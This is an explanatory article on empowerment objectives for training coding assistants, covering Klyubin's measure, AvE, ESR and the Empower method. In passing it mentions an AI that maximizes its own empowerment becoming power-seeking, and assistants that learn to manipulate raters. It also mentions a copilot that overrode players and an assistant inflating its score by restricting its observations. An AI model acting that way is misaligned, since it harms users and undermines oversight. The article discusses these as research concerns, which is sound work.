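# Empowerment objectives for language-model coding and agentic assistants

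## What coding assistants do and what empowerment means

A coding assistant uses a large language model to write code for or alongside a programmer. Developers usually train such assistants in part on people's judgements, such as ratings or comparisons of what the assistant wrote. An empowerment objective is a proposed alternative that trains the assistant to increase the user's influence over what happens next, and estimates that influence without asking users for ratings. An assistant trained this way should write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

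Suppose a programmer wants a function that cleans up a list of orders, and has typed its name and the comment "remove duplicates". The assistant proposes thirty lines, which look right, and the programmer accepts them. But the code treats two orders as duplicates when they share an order number, whereas the programmer meant two orders by the same customer on the same day. Most of the lines are fine, but the programmer still has to find the wrong ones and fix whatever depends on them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) starts from this pattern of a large accepted block with one wrong assumption inside it. On the paper's account, the code is realistic, in that a competent programmer could have written every line for a different purpose.

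### Completion assistants and agents

The tool in that example is a completion assistant, like today's inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot. According to GitHub's *Application card* for the feature, the software takes the code around the cursor, adds context such as snippets from other open files, and sends it all to a language model. The editor shows the model's suggestion as dimmed text at the cursor, which Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* calls ghost text. The user can accept all or part of the suggestion, dismiss it, or keep typing. No suggested code enters the file until the user accepts it. GitHub warns that a suggestion may look valid but not reflect what the developer intended.

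Researchers work with a simpler version. In Ellis and colleagues' set-up, the assistant proposes a continuation of the text written so far, called the prefix. The user accepts or rejects the proposal and adds some text, and the assistant then proposes a continuation of the longer prefix. This repeats until the user declares the program finished. The acceptance rate is the share of proposals that the user accepts.

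Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) complain in *AssistanceZero* that Copilot's suggestions cannot ask the user questions when the task is ambiguous. Ellis and colleagues are less concerned about this, because questions interrupt people who are trying to concentrate. When the task is unclear, a completion assistant's only sensible option is to stop writing. Where a suggestion ends therefore matters about as much as what it contains. A good place to stop is a decision point, where the user's choice affects the result.

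An agent takes on a whole task. The user of Claude Code, for example, describes what they want, and the software then gathers context, takes action and verifies the results, which are the phases listed in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The model calls tools to search files, edit them and run tests, receives the results, and repeats until it judges the task done or needs more context. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a user asks for a "like" button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result. A completion assistant shows its text before anything enters the file, so the programmer can see a wrong assumption at that point, but an agent may have edited six files based on the order-number rule before the programmer reads any of them.

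### How the models learn

Both kinds of assistant use a language model, which handles text as tokens, short pieces that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a longer passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so it falls quickly even when each token is likely. Ten tokens at 0.95 each have a joint probability of about 0.60, and thirty have about 0.21.

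Pretraining on a large body of text gives the model these probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it further to reproduce example outputs. For code completion, an example can be a prefix from an existing program and the text its author wrote next. The model learns how much to write from these examples, as well as what to write. If every example stops after ten tokens, the model learns to stop after ten tokens, whether or not that is a sensible place to hand over to the programmer.

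Preference training uses people's judgements of outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators say which responses they prefer, a reward model learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant to fit the preferences without a separate reward model. In a code editor, a user's acceptance or rejection of a suggestion can replace an annotator's judgement. The term "feedback-trained assistant" covers assistants trained in any of these ways. Laidlaw and colleagues describe pretraining, then SFT, then RLHF as the dominant way to build general assistants.

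### Influence, measured in bits

Training an assistant to increase someone's influence requires a number for influence, and information theory has one to offer. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty of a random choice. For a choice $X$ whose options $x$ have probabilities $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits. If the programmer with the list of orders could have any of four equally likely rules in mind for what counts as a duplicate, each rule has probability 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits. That is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which rule the programmer means. If everyone already knows the rule, the entropy is zero.

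Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $A$ be the programmer's choice and $S$ the cleaned list that results from it:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

Here $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the choice is known. Suppose the four rules produce four different lists. The result is uncertain by 2 bits before the choice is known and by 0 bits afterwards, so the mutual information is 2 bits. Now suppose the original list holds a single order. All four rules produce the same list, so the result is never uncertain and the mutual information is 0 bits. The programmer still has four options, but the choice among them no longer affects the result. The mutual information is also zero if a lottery picks one of four results whatever the programmer does, because the result is uncertain by 2 bits both before and after the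 choice is known.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, built their measure from this quantity, though not with assistants in mind. They wanted a general account of what makes a situation good for an animal or a machine, one that nobody would have to redesign for each species and task. In their view, sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Similarly, a player in the board game Othello is better off on average with more available moves. But simply counting actions would be misleading, because many actions lead to the same outcome and some have unpredictable outcomes.

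Their solution treats the agent's actions as a message and the world as the channel that carries it. The message arrives at the agent's own sensors some steps later. Channel capacity, a standard quantity in the theory of communication, is the largest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out, over all possible ways of choosing the input. Empowerment is the capacity of this particular channel:

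$$\mathfrak{E}_t = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;\, S_{t+n}).$$

Empowerment measures, in bits, how strongly the later state $S_{t+n}$ depends on the $n$ actions the agent takes starting at time $t$, when the agent chooses among all possible action sequences in the way that makes this dependence strongest.

When every action has one certain outcome, the formula for empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive in a survey also titled *Empowerment*. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. Two moves give it 25 possible sequences. In the open, these lead to only 13 different cells, so its two-step empowerment is $\log_2 13$, about 3.7 bits. In a corner, where walls block two of the four directions, the same sequences lead to 6 cells, and empowerment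 falls to about 2.6 bits.

Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures potential. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even with no plan to open a bottle, and empowerment is meant to capture that sort of preparedness. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a 2026 paper that applies the definition to a person with a robot helper, describes the maximizing behaviour as a way to score the situation, not as a prediction of what the person will do.

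### From the agent's own empowerment to the user's

An agent that maximizes its own empowerment avoids corners and traps, as well as death, which would leave it with zero bits of empowerment. Such an agent is not very useful for tasks that people give it. Salge and colleagues note that it will not seek out a goal set by someone else if that goal lies in a state with few options. In a capable system, this objective could be harmful. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant trained to empower itself would be a general power-seeking agent.

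The proposal for assistants keeps the same formula, but $A$ now stands for the user's actions. The assistant becomes part of the channel because it helps determine what those actions lead to, and it is trained to make the channel carry as much information as possible.

Researchers made this change gradually. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, programmed a companion character for a dungeon game to maximize a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (0.5), the companion's influence on what the player perceives (0.3), and the companion's own empowerment (0.2). The program had no rule about protecting the player, but a dead player has no empowerment, so when an enemy took aim at the player, positions scored higher if the companion faced the enemy at close range or stepped into the line of fire. Salge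 and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed a similar approach for robots, using the human's empowerment as a stand-in for the human's safety.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, dropped the helper's own empowerment. Their robot gets a reward for the human's empowerment, plus general rewards for things like avoiding collisions. They illustrate the idea with a person who faces four closed doors. Door A is too small to pass through, and door D leads to the same place as door C. A robot that tries to guess the person's destination may open B when the person wanted C. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment opens B and C and leaves the others shut, since opening them would add no new place to go. Du and colleagues also describe a hallway blocked by heavy objects. The robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move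 the objects and let the person walk. They acknowledge that either may be appropriate, depending on the context, but they designed their method to clear the path.

In programming, clearing the path would mean writing the routine code and leaving the rule about duplicates to the programmer. The 2005 formula cannot quite express this. Suppose a programmer at a routine spot could type four things, each with a different result, but types the obvious one 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time. The capacity is still 2 bits, because the maximum is taken over everything the programmer might do, but the mutual information under the programmer's actual habits is only 0.24 bits. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) call this second kind of quantity effective empowerment. Ellis and colleagues base Empower, their method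 for training language-model assistants, on it.

### Two ways to serve a hidden goal

Every assistant discussed so far serves someone whose goal it cannot observe directly. The standard formal model of this situation is the assistance game. In the version from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The robot has to learn this from what the human does, and the human has a reason to teach it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a coding task, the hidden part could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. These games are hard to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for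 the repeated version. Their guarantee is only approximate, and the paper proves that achieving a better approximation factor is computationally intractable.

As Ellis and colleagues note, both ways of training an assistant fit this model. Training on preferences is an assistance game in which the human's only role is to supply information about the reward. Training for empowerment replaces the unknown reward with the user's influence, on the theory that someone with more influence can pursue whatever the goal turns out to be.

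The case for empowerment is that users' judgements take effort to collect and can mislead, as when the programmer pressed "accept" on the thirty lines. People's preferences also change and are hard to write down as a reward, and an assistant that optimizes for approval may learn to manipulate the people who give it. On this view, the assistant should do what is obvious and leave the rest to the user. The case for feedback is that a user's judgement, however flawed, is evidence of what that user wants, whereas influence is at best a means to it. A programmer might be glad to have the assistant settle the rule about duplicates, but could not convey that preference through empowerment training.

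Much of this disagreement is about facts. It is unclear whether predictable text ends where the user's decisions begin, since a model can be confident about the order-number rule and wrong about this programmer. It is also unclear whether programmers get more correct work done, with less effort, when the assistant stops early, and whether an assistant trained on their accepted and rejected suggestions would learn to stop in the same places. Another open question is what stopping at a decision point means for an agent that makes hundreds of small choices before anyone looks. Whether more influence for the user is good for the user, and for everyone else, is a question of value that better experiments alone would not settle. The title of a 2025 paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, describes the concern about other people.

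## The case for assisting without inferring goals

The case for an empowerment objective begins with how hard it is to work out what someone wants. The usual approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. The assistant then pursues that reward for the person. This works very well if the inferred reward is right, but supporters of empowerment doubt that it often will be.

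People's actions are poor evidence of their goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues) points out that people act suboptimally, may not know their own goals, and change their preferences. A programmer who writes a slow loop may want it for readability or may not know the faster version, and the code looks the same either way. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) objects that assistance games require a true utility function that the assistant can identify. It cites research arguing that human goals are changing and non-identifiable, meaning that other goals fit the same behaviour equally well, so more observation does not settle which one the person has.

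An assistant that acts on a wrong guess about a person's goal can do worse than one that makes no guess. To show how, Du and colleagues built a small gridworld in which a simulated person stands in the centre with heavy blocks on all four sides, and a robot can move the blocks. One version of the robot keeps a list of candidate goals and updates their probabilities after each step the person takes. With two candidates, one correct, the person reached the goal in every trial, in 2.57 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55 per cent when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50 per cent when the list included every cell. In the failed trials, the robot was mistaken or uncertain about the goal and pushed a block on top of it. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, and nothing changed until time ran out.

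A second version of the robot maximized the person's empowerment and kept no list of goals. The person succeeded in every trial but took 4.8 steps on average. Du and colleagues accept that inferring the goal works better when the list of goals is short and correct.

The positive half of the argument is that influence helps with many goals at once. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. The person with the key has more influence over where they end up, so they are better placed to do almost anything they might want to do outside. The paper also cites mathematical work suggesting that most reward functions favour keeping future choices open. An assistant can therefore increase a person's influence without knowing their goals, as long as it knows which actions are the person's and what tends to follow from them.

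Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, similarly proposed an agent that tries to maximize the number of states another agent can reach. Myers and colleagues compare their version to good parenting, which puts a child in a position to make important decisions and does not prescribe the best outcome.

### Estimating influence by random play

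Empowerment has to be estimated before it can be used as a training signal. Du and colleagues' method, AvE (Assistance via Empowerment), estimates it from rollouts, which are simulated runs of random actions from the current state. In the gridworld, they sampled 1,000 rollouts and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. In a continuous world, nearly every rollout ends in a slightly different state, so they used the variance of the end states instead. Variance is quick to compute, but it also rises when the outcome is random regardless of what the person does, so the substitute makes sense only if noise is low and roughly equal everywhere. The method also needs a way to simulate the future, and random sampling covers a smaller share of possible futures as their number grows. With six possible actions, there are about 60 million different ten-step sequences.

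The variance estimate was good enough for a simple game. In Lunar Lander, the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Twenty people played it with a copilot program that could override their controls. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot had been trained with an empowerment bonus, based on ten rollouts per state, and 17 per cent of the time when it had been trained without one. The copilot trained with the bonus had learned to steady the craft without being programmed to. But when Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

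### Effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues changed both the quantity and the way of estimating it. Effective empowerment depends on the person's actual habits and how they affect later states. To define "later", they let $S^+$ be the state $K$ steps ahead, where $K$ is random and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 controls how large it tends to be. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it averages about ten steps, and closer to 1 it reaches much further. If the current state is $s_t$ and the person's action is $a^H_t$, the action's influence is

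$$I(a^H_t; S^+ \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(S^+ \mid s_t, a^H_t)}{P(S^+ \mid s_t)}\right].$$

The fraction compares how likely a later state is given the person's action with how likely it is when the action is unknown. If the two probabilities are always equal, the logarithm is zero and the person has no influence. Effective empowerment adds this influence up over time, with less weight on later moments:

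$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; S^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the assistant, which give the probability of each action in each state. Because the formula sums over time, an assistant can score well by acting now to give the person influence later, such as by moving a block several steps before the person reaches it.

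The definition does not maximize over possible behaviour, partly because the assistant can observe what the person does, but not what a more capable person might have done in the same place. Myers and colleagues also see this as an advantage, because people's behaviour reflects what they want. An assistant that works from that behaviour should therefore help them reach states they care about, whereas AvE's random rollouts give equal credit to places nobody would visit. The drawback is that someone who always takes the same route has zero effective empowerment along it, even if it is exactly the route they want and they could leave it at any time.

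### Learning the ratio without a simulator

In a game that the assistant sees as images, nobody can write down the probability of every later state. Myers and colleagues' algorithm, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), avoids this by training neural networks to compare probabilities. It learns three representations, each a list of numbers:

- $\phi(s, a^R, a^H)$ represents the current state together with the assistant's action $a^R$ and the person's action $a^H$.
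- $\phi'(s, a^R)$ represents the same situation without the person's action.
- $\psi(s^+)$ represents a later state.

Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a single score for how well a situation and a later state go together.

The training is a matching exercise. The program takes a batch of $N$ recorded situations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the states $y_1, \dots, y_N$ that really followed them. For each situation it has to pick out the right later state from the batch, and for each later state the right situation. The representations should make this objective as large as possible:

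$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\log \frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_i^\top y_j}} + \log \frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j^\top y_i}}\right].$$

This is a two-way version of the InfoNCE loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). They showed that a program trained to match situations with their futures learns about probabilities, because the best way to identify the true future among random ones is to score each candidate by how much more likely it is in this situation than in general.

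Using both directions matters. If the program only has to match situations to later states, the ideal score can contain an extra term that depends on the current state and action, as *PRTS* (2026) notes in describing a similar method for robots. A term like that could make some situations look empowering for no reason. Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Inference via Interpolation*, prove that the two-way version leaves only a single constant. For a later state $g$, the two ideal scores are then

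$$\phi(s, a^R, a^H)^\top \psi(g) = \log P(g \mid s, a^R, a^H) - \log P(g) - \log C_1,$$

$$\phi'(s, a^R)^\top \psi(g) = \log P(g \mid s, a^R) - \log P(g) - \log C_2.$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes $\log P(g)$, the general frequency of the later state, and leaves

$$\log \frac{P(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(g \mid s, a^R)} + \log \frac{C_2}{C_1}.$$

The first term is the log ratio from the definition of influence, with the assistant's action included on both sides. The second term is constant, so it does not affect which behaviour is best, at least when episodes are equally long.

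Suppose a person in the gridworld steps in each of the four directions equally often. They later end up in a certain cell 32 per cent of the time after stepping east and never after the other moves, so the overall probability is 8 per cent. When the person steps east and later reaches that cell, the ratio of the two probabilities is 4, and its base-2 logarithm is 2 bits. If blocks surround the person, trying to step east changes nothing, so the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is zero. An assistant rewarded for increasing this logarithm has a reason to move the blocks.

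That is how Myers and colleagues use it. The assistant's reward is

$$r = \big(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\big)^\top \psi(g),$$

where $g$ is a later state from the recorded play. The assistant and the person act together for a while, the program stores what happened, the three representations train on the record, and the assistant trains by reinforcement learning on the resulting reward. Then the cycle repeats. The program never estimates a goal, and it needs no simulator for rollouts.

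Myers and colleagues also found that removing the assistant's action from the representations slowed learning considerably, especially in gridworlds with many blocks. Training the assistant to choose the most empowering immediate action, ignoring later rewards, gave much worse results than the standard setting of $\gamma = 0.9$.

### From influence to reward

All of this is worthwhile only if people with more influence get more of what they want. Heitzig and Potham complain that classical empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Myers and colleagues offer a partial answer in their Theorem 3.1, which they believe is the first formal link between maximizing empowerment and maximizing reward:

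$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J}.$$

$\mathcal{J}$ is the person's reward, averaged over the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action, and $e$ is about 2.718. Rearranging the theorem shows that $\mathcal{J}$ is at least $(e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. If $\beta$ is 2 and effective empowerment $\mathcal{E}$ is 0.04, measured with natural logarithms, the average reward is at least 0.27.

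The theorem assumes a noisily rational person, who is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. The person chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the reward they can expect after taking it. If $\beta = 2$ and the only two actions have $Q$ values of 1 and 0, the person chooses the better one 88 per cent of the time.

It also assumes that goals are spread uniformly over states, so that every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely. Myers and colleagues suggest reading this as uncertainty about one person's goal, or as a population of people who want different things. This is a strong assumption because, for example, most possible texts in a code editor are gibberish that no programmer wants. They acknowledge that other distributions of goals would need a correction term.

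The proof also assumes that every state is reachable, so that the starting point no longer matters far enough ahead. An irreversible mistake, like deleting the only copy of a file, would break that part of the argument. Finally, the horizon must be long, with $\gamma$ sufficiently close to 1. The theorem does not specify how close, so it is unclear whether it covers the experiments, which use $\gamma = 0.9$.

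In the proof, the direct effect of any single action fades over a very long horizon. The action is then connected to the distant future only through the person's goal, which shapes both what they do now and where they eventually spend their time. So an action cannot carry more information about that future than it carries about the goal. A noisily rational person's actions carry information about the goal only if some actions are worth more than others. If every action were equally good, the person would choose at random, and an observer would learn nothing. A person can therefore have large influence over the distant future only if they benefit from their choices.

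This guarantee covers an average over goals, so a single user with a single goal could do badly under it. Suppose an assistant's behaviour raises the reward for nine goals out of ten by 0.1 and lowers it for the tenth by 0.5. The average rises by 0.04, but a user with the tenth goal is worse off. The average could also fall while empowerment rises, as long as it stays above the guaranteed lower bound. If the user's goal is fixed from the outset, the argument gives no useful lower bound, because there is no uncertainty about the goal for the user's actions to reduce, and so those actions carry no information about it.

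Heitzig and Potham's own solution includes goals in the measure. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the discounted probability that the person would attain it, then combine the estimates. Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The assistant still does not need to know which goal the person actually has, but it needs a model of how people behave given each goal, which ESR does not require.

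### A gridworld and a kitchen

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR on a version of Du and colleagues' gridworld, in which a simulated human had to reach a goal cell and the assistant could move blocks one step at a time. With 2 blocks, ESR and AvE earned similar final rewards, though ESR learned more slowly. With 5, 7 and 10 blocks, ESR did significantly better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that moved blocks at random. Two other methods, which inferred the human's goal and a reward function respectively, also failed on everything but the easiest version, even though the goal-inference method had a model of how the world worked. These results, from 20 training runs per method, support the claim that learned representations handle complexity better than random rollouts do.

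The harder test was Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. In Myers and colleagues' experiments, a program trained by imitation played the human's part, and the assistant saw the kitchen as an image.

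*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how the kitchens differ in what they require of players. Cramped Room has one pot in a small space, so the players must stay out of each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, one player is closer to the onions and the other to the serving area, so they do better by dividing the work. Coordination Ring has narrow corridors where players can easily block each other.

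| Kitchen | Random assistant | AvE | Reward inference | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 69.26 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 91.33 ± 4.08 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 59.36 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 72.00 ± 5.37 |
| Coordination Ring | 6.02 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 8.40 ± 0.69 |

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen. The random assistant is a more informative baseline than reward inference because it did about as well in two kitchens and far better in Cramped Room. ESR beat the random assistant by 32 per cent in Cramped Room, 21 per cent in Asymmetric Advantages and 40 per cent in Coordination Ring. The gain in Coordination Ring is small in absolute terms. If the scores count only served soups, 8.40 is less than half a soup per game, and the result comes from five training runs.

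Surprisingly, the reward-inference assistant did worse than one that moved at random, possibly because an assistant with a wrong idea of the task can stay in front of the only pot, blocking it, while a random one soon moves away. A method that loses to random movement is a weak example of reward inference. It also inferred its reward from behaviour alone, so the comparison does not show how ESR would perform against an assistant trained on people's explicit judgements.

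In one Coordination Ring episode with two pots, one of them nearly full, the trained assistant waited for the human to put an onion in the emptier pot and then added one there itself. Myers and colleagues describe this as following the human's lead. The objective should produce this behavior, because it gives the human's choice of pot larger consequences. It may not be the quickest way to make soup, since someone who only wanted soup would probably have topped up the fuller pot.

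All of these experiments used simulated humans, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. They also warn that empowerment may conflict with what a person wants, and they list several technical limits. ESR assumes that the assistant and the human share the same view of the world. An assistant that could restrict its own observations might raise its estimate of the person's influence without helping. The assistant must also be able to observe the human's actions, which may be difficult for a household robot but is easy in a code editor, where the actions are keystrokes and accepted suggestions. The bigger obstacle in a code editor is that ESR learns by trial and error. Its training curves run from about 250,000 steps with 2 blocks to 1.5 million with 10, and few programmers would tolerate an assistant that needed close to that much practice with them.

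## The Empower method: learning where to stop a completion

Empower trains an assistant on existing programs, so the assistant doesn't need to interact with programmers during training. Ellis and colleagues use a language model to find predictable stretches of text in these programs, then train the assistant to write those stretches and stop. Their addition to ordinary supervised fine-tuning is a rule for how long each example should be.

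The method has five steps:

1. Take a finished program from a stored collection.
2. Cut it at a random point. The text before the cut is the prefix, and stands for what a programmer has typed so far.
3. Run a language model, the likelihood estimator, on the prefix and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually follows in the program.
4. Multiply these probabilities together, token by token, and keep the longest continuation whose joint probability stays above a cut-off.
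5. Fine-tune the assistant to produce that continuation after that prefix, and then to stop.

The number of tokens to keep is

$$i^* = \max\Big\{\, i : \sum_{k=1}^{i} \log_2 \frac{1}{\hat{\pi}(\ell_{n+k} \mid \ell_{1:n+k-1})} < \eta \,\Big\}.$$

Here $n$ is the length of the prefix $\ell_{1:n}$, $\ell_{n+k}$ is the $k$-th token after it, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the probability the estimator assigns to that token given all the text before it. The sum is the negative log-likelihood of the continuation, which rises as the text becomes less likely. In base 2, it is 1 bit for a passage with probability 1/2 and 2 bits for one with probability 1/4. The threshold $\eta$ is also in bits, and the sum is below $\eta$ exactly when the continuation's probability is above $2^{-\eta}$. Adding a token never lowers the sum, so the computer can add the terms in order and stop when the sum reaches $\eta$.

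### One line, token by token

Suppose one of the stored programs cleans up a list of orders, and its author counts two orders as duplicates if the same customer placed them on the same day. The cut falls just before the line `key = order.customer, order.day`, which defines what makes an order unique. The estimator might score the start of that line as follows:

| Token | Probability | Joint probability so far | Bits used so far |
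|---|---|---|---|
| `key` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| `=` | 0.98 | 0.970 | 0.04 |
| `order` | 0.95 | 0.922 | 0.12 |
| `.` | 0.97 | 0.894 | 0.16 |
| `customer` | 0.40 | 0.358 | 1.48 |

For their main tests with simulated programmers, Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.32, which puts the cut-off near 0.80. The first four tokens fit within this limit and the fifth does not, so the training example is `key = order.` followed by a signal to stop. From examples like this, the assistant learns to write as far as the dot and let the programmer name the field. The example would end in the same place if the fifth token were `number` and the estimator gave it a probability of 0.50. The fifth token would need a probability of about 0.90 to be included.

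The assistant in the user study learned from examples cut at $\eta = 4$, where the cut-off is about 0.06. At this setting, `customer` fits with 2.5 bits left over, so the example continues past it. If every later token had a probability of 0.9, the example would continue for another sixteen tokens. An assistant trained on examples like this learns to write the field name too. But when it helps a real programmer, it has no finished file to copy from, so it has to write whichever field seems likely, which could well be the order number.

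The budget covers the whole continuation, so length uses it up as well as surprise. If every token in a program had the same probability, the longest continuations would be:

| Probability of each token | Tokens kept at η = 0.32 | Tokens kept at η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 22 | 275 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 54 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 26 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3 |

At the stricter setting, many small uncertainties can therefore add up and end an example in the middle of routine code, where there is nothing to decide. The example can also be empty if the first token is too unlikely. At the looser setting, an example can continue through three 50/50 choices in a row.

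The estimator scores the text the author wrote, which may not be the text it rates most likely. Suppose it gives `number` a probability of 0.95 and `customer` 0.02. If the author wrote `customer`, the example ends before that word at either setting, because 0.02 is below both cut-offs, and the estimator's wrong prediction never enters the training data. If the author wrote `number`, the word passes at both settings, and the assistant learns to fill in the rule about duplicates instead of leaving it to the programmer.

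The estimator and the threshold are not used after training. By then, the assistant has learned to produce a stop signal in places like those where its training examples ended. Another option is to decide when to stop by measuring the model's uncertainty while it writes. *Chat-Ghosting* (2025), which compares ways to complete the messages people type into chat systems, reports tests of this approach with two older language models, T5 and GPT-2. Overall, early stopping gave a better trade-off than cutting every suggestion at a fixed length. It also lets developers change the threshold at any time, whereas changing Empower's threshold requires new training examples and another round of fine-tuning. However, Empower needs no extra check during use.

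### Why the assistant should write the predictable part

Boilerplate is standard code that looks much the same in every program, so what a programmer types when writing it is easy to predict. Ellis and colleagues argue that such typing carries little information about how the program will turn out, and that the programmer therefore has little influence while doing it. They use a simplified form of effective empowerment, which measures the influence of what a person actually tends to do. They count only the influence of the user's next piece of text, which amounts to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.

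Let $\ell^H_{n+1}$ be what the user writes next and $\ell^+$ the text at some later point. The influence of the first on the second is the mutual information

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

The first entropy is the uncertainty about what the user will write, given the text so far. The second is the uncertainty that remains after the later text is also known. The second entropy cannot be negative, so the influence is never greater than the first. In the earlier example, the programmer types the obvious thing 97 per cent of the time and each of three alternatives 1 per cent of the time. The entropy is 0.24 bits, so the programmer's influence there is at most 0.24 bits, whatever text follows.

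Calculating the entropy exactly would require the true probability of everything the user might write, which nobody has. The method instead takes one thing that somebody did write and uses its negative log-likelihood under a language model:

$$H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) \approx -\log \hat{\pi}(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

Empower compares this estimate with the threshold. If the model's probabilities match the programmer's habits, the estimate is right on average, but a single sample can be far off. In the 97 per cent case, it gives 0.04 bits if the programmer typed the obvious thing and 6.6 bits if they typed one of the others. Ellis and colleagues call the estimate a rough approximation that works well in practice.

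The bound supports the claim that predictable text carries little influence, so the assistant can write it without taking much control from the user. It does not show whether unpredictable text marks a decision the user cares about. The rest of the argument is more intuitive. If the assistant writes `key = order.`, the user next chooses the field, which affects which orders survive the clean-up. The user reaches a real choice sooner and with less effort. But a measure with $\gamma = 0$ does not count influence the user gains later, and Empower never calculates how much a suggestion increases that influence. This makes it much simpler than ESR, the earlier method for gridworlds and kitchens, which rewarded the assistant for its estimated effect on the person's influence over time.

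In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) study when empowerment helps with tasks not yet specified. They prove that, in worlds with a finite number of states, greater classical empowerment guarantees more ability to adapt to a new reward if the possible rewards are spread evenly in every direction. When they are spread unevenly, as programmers' goals surely are, a state with high empowerment may provide no such ability. These proofs do not carry over directly to Empower's rule, which differs from classical empowerment, but they are a reason to be cautious about assuming that influence is useful for whatever a programmer might want.

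### Training without ratings or tests

Empower takes its training examples from finished programs. In each example, the prefix is the situation, the text after it is the right continuation, and the estimator determines how much of that continuation to use. Empower therefore doesn't need a record of what people thought of the assistant's suggestions. It also doesn't need a reward that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, which some other methods require.

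Machine-learning researchers call this self-supervised training, because the labels come from the data itself. Pretraining is also self-supervised. Ellis and colleagues suggest that developers might also use a self-supervised objective for post-training, the later stage that turns a language model into an assistant. This would let them use very large collections of text, since additional examples would require computing time but no human attention.

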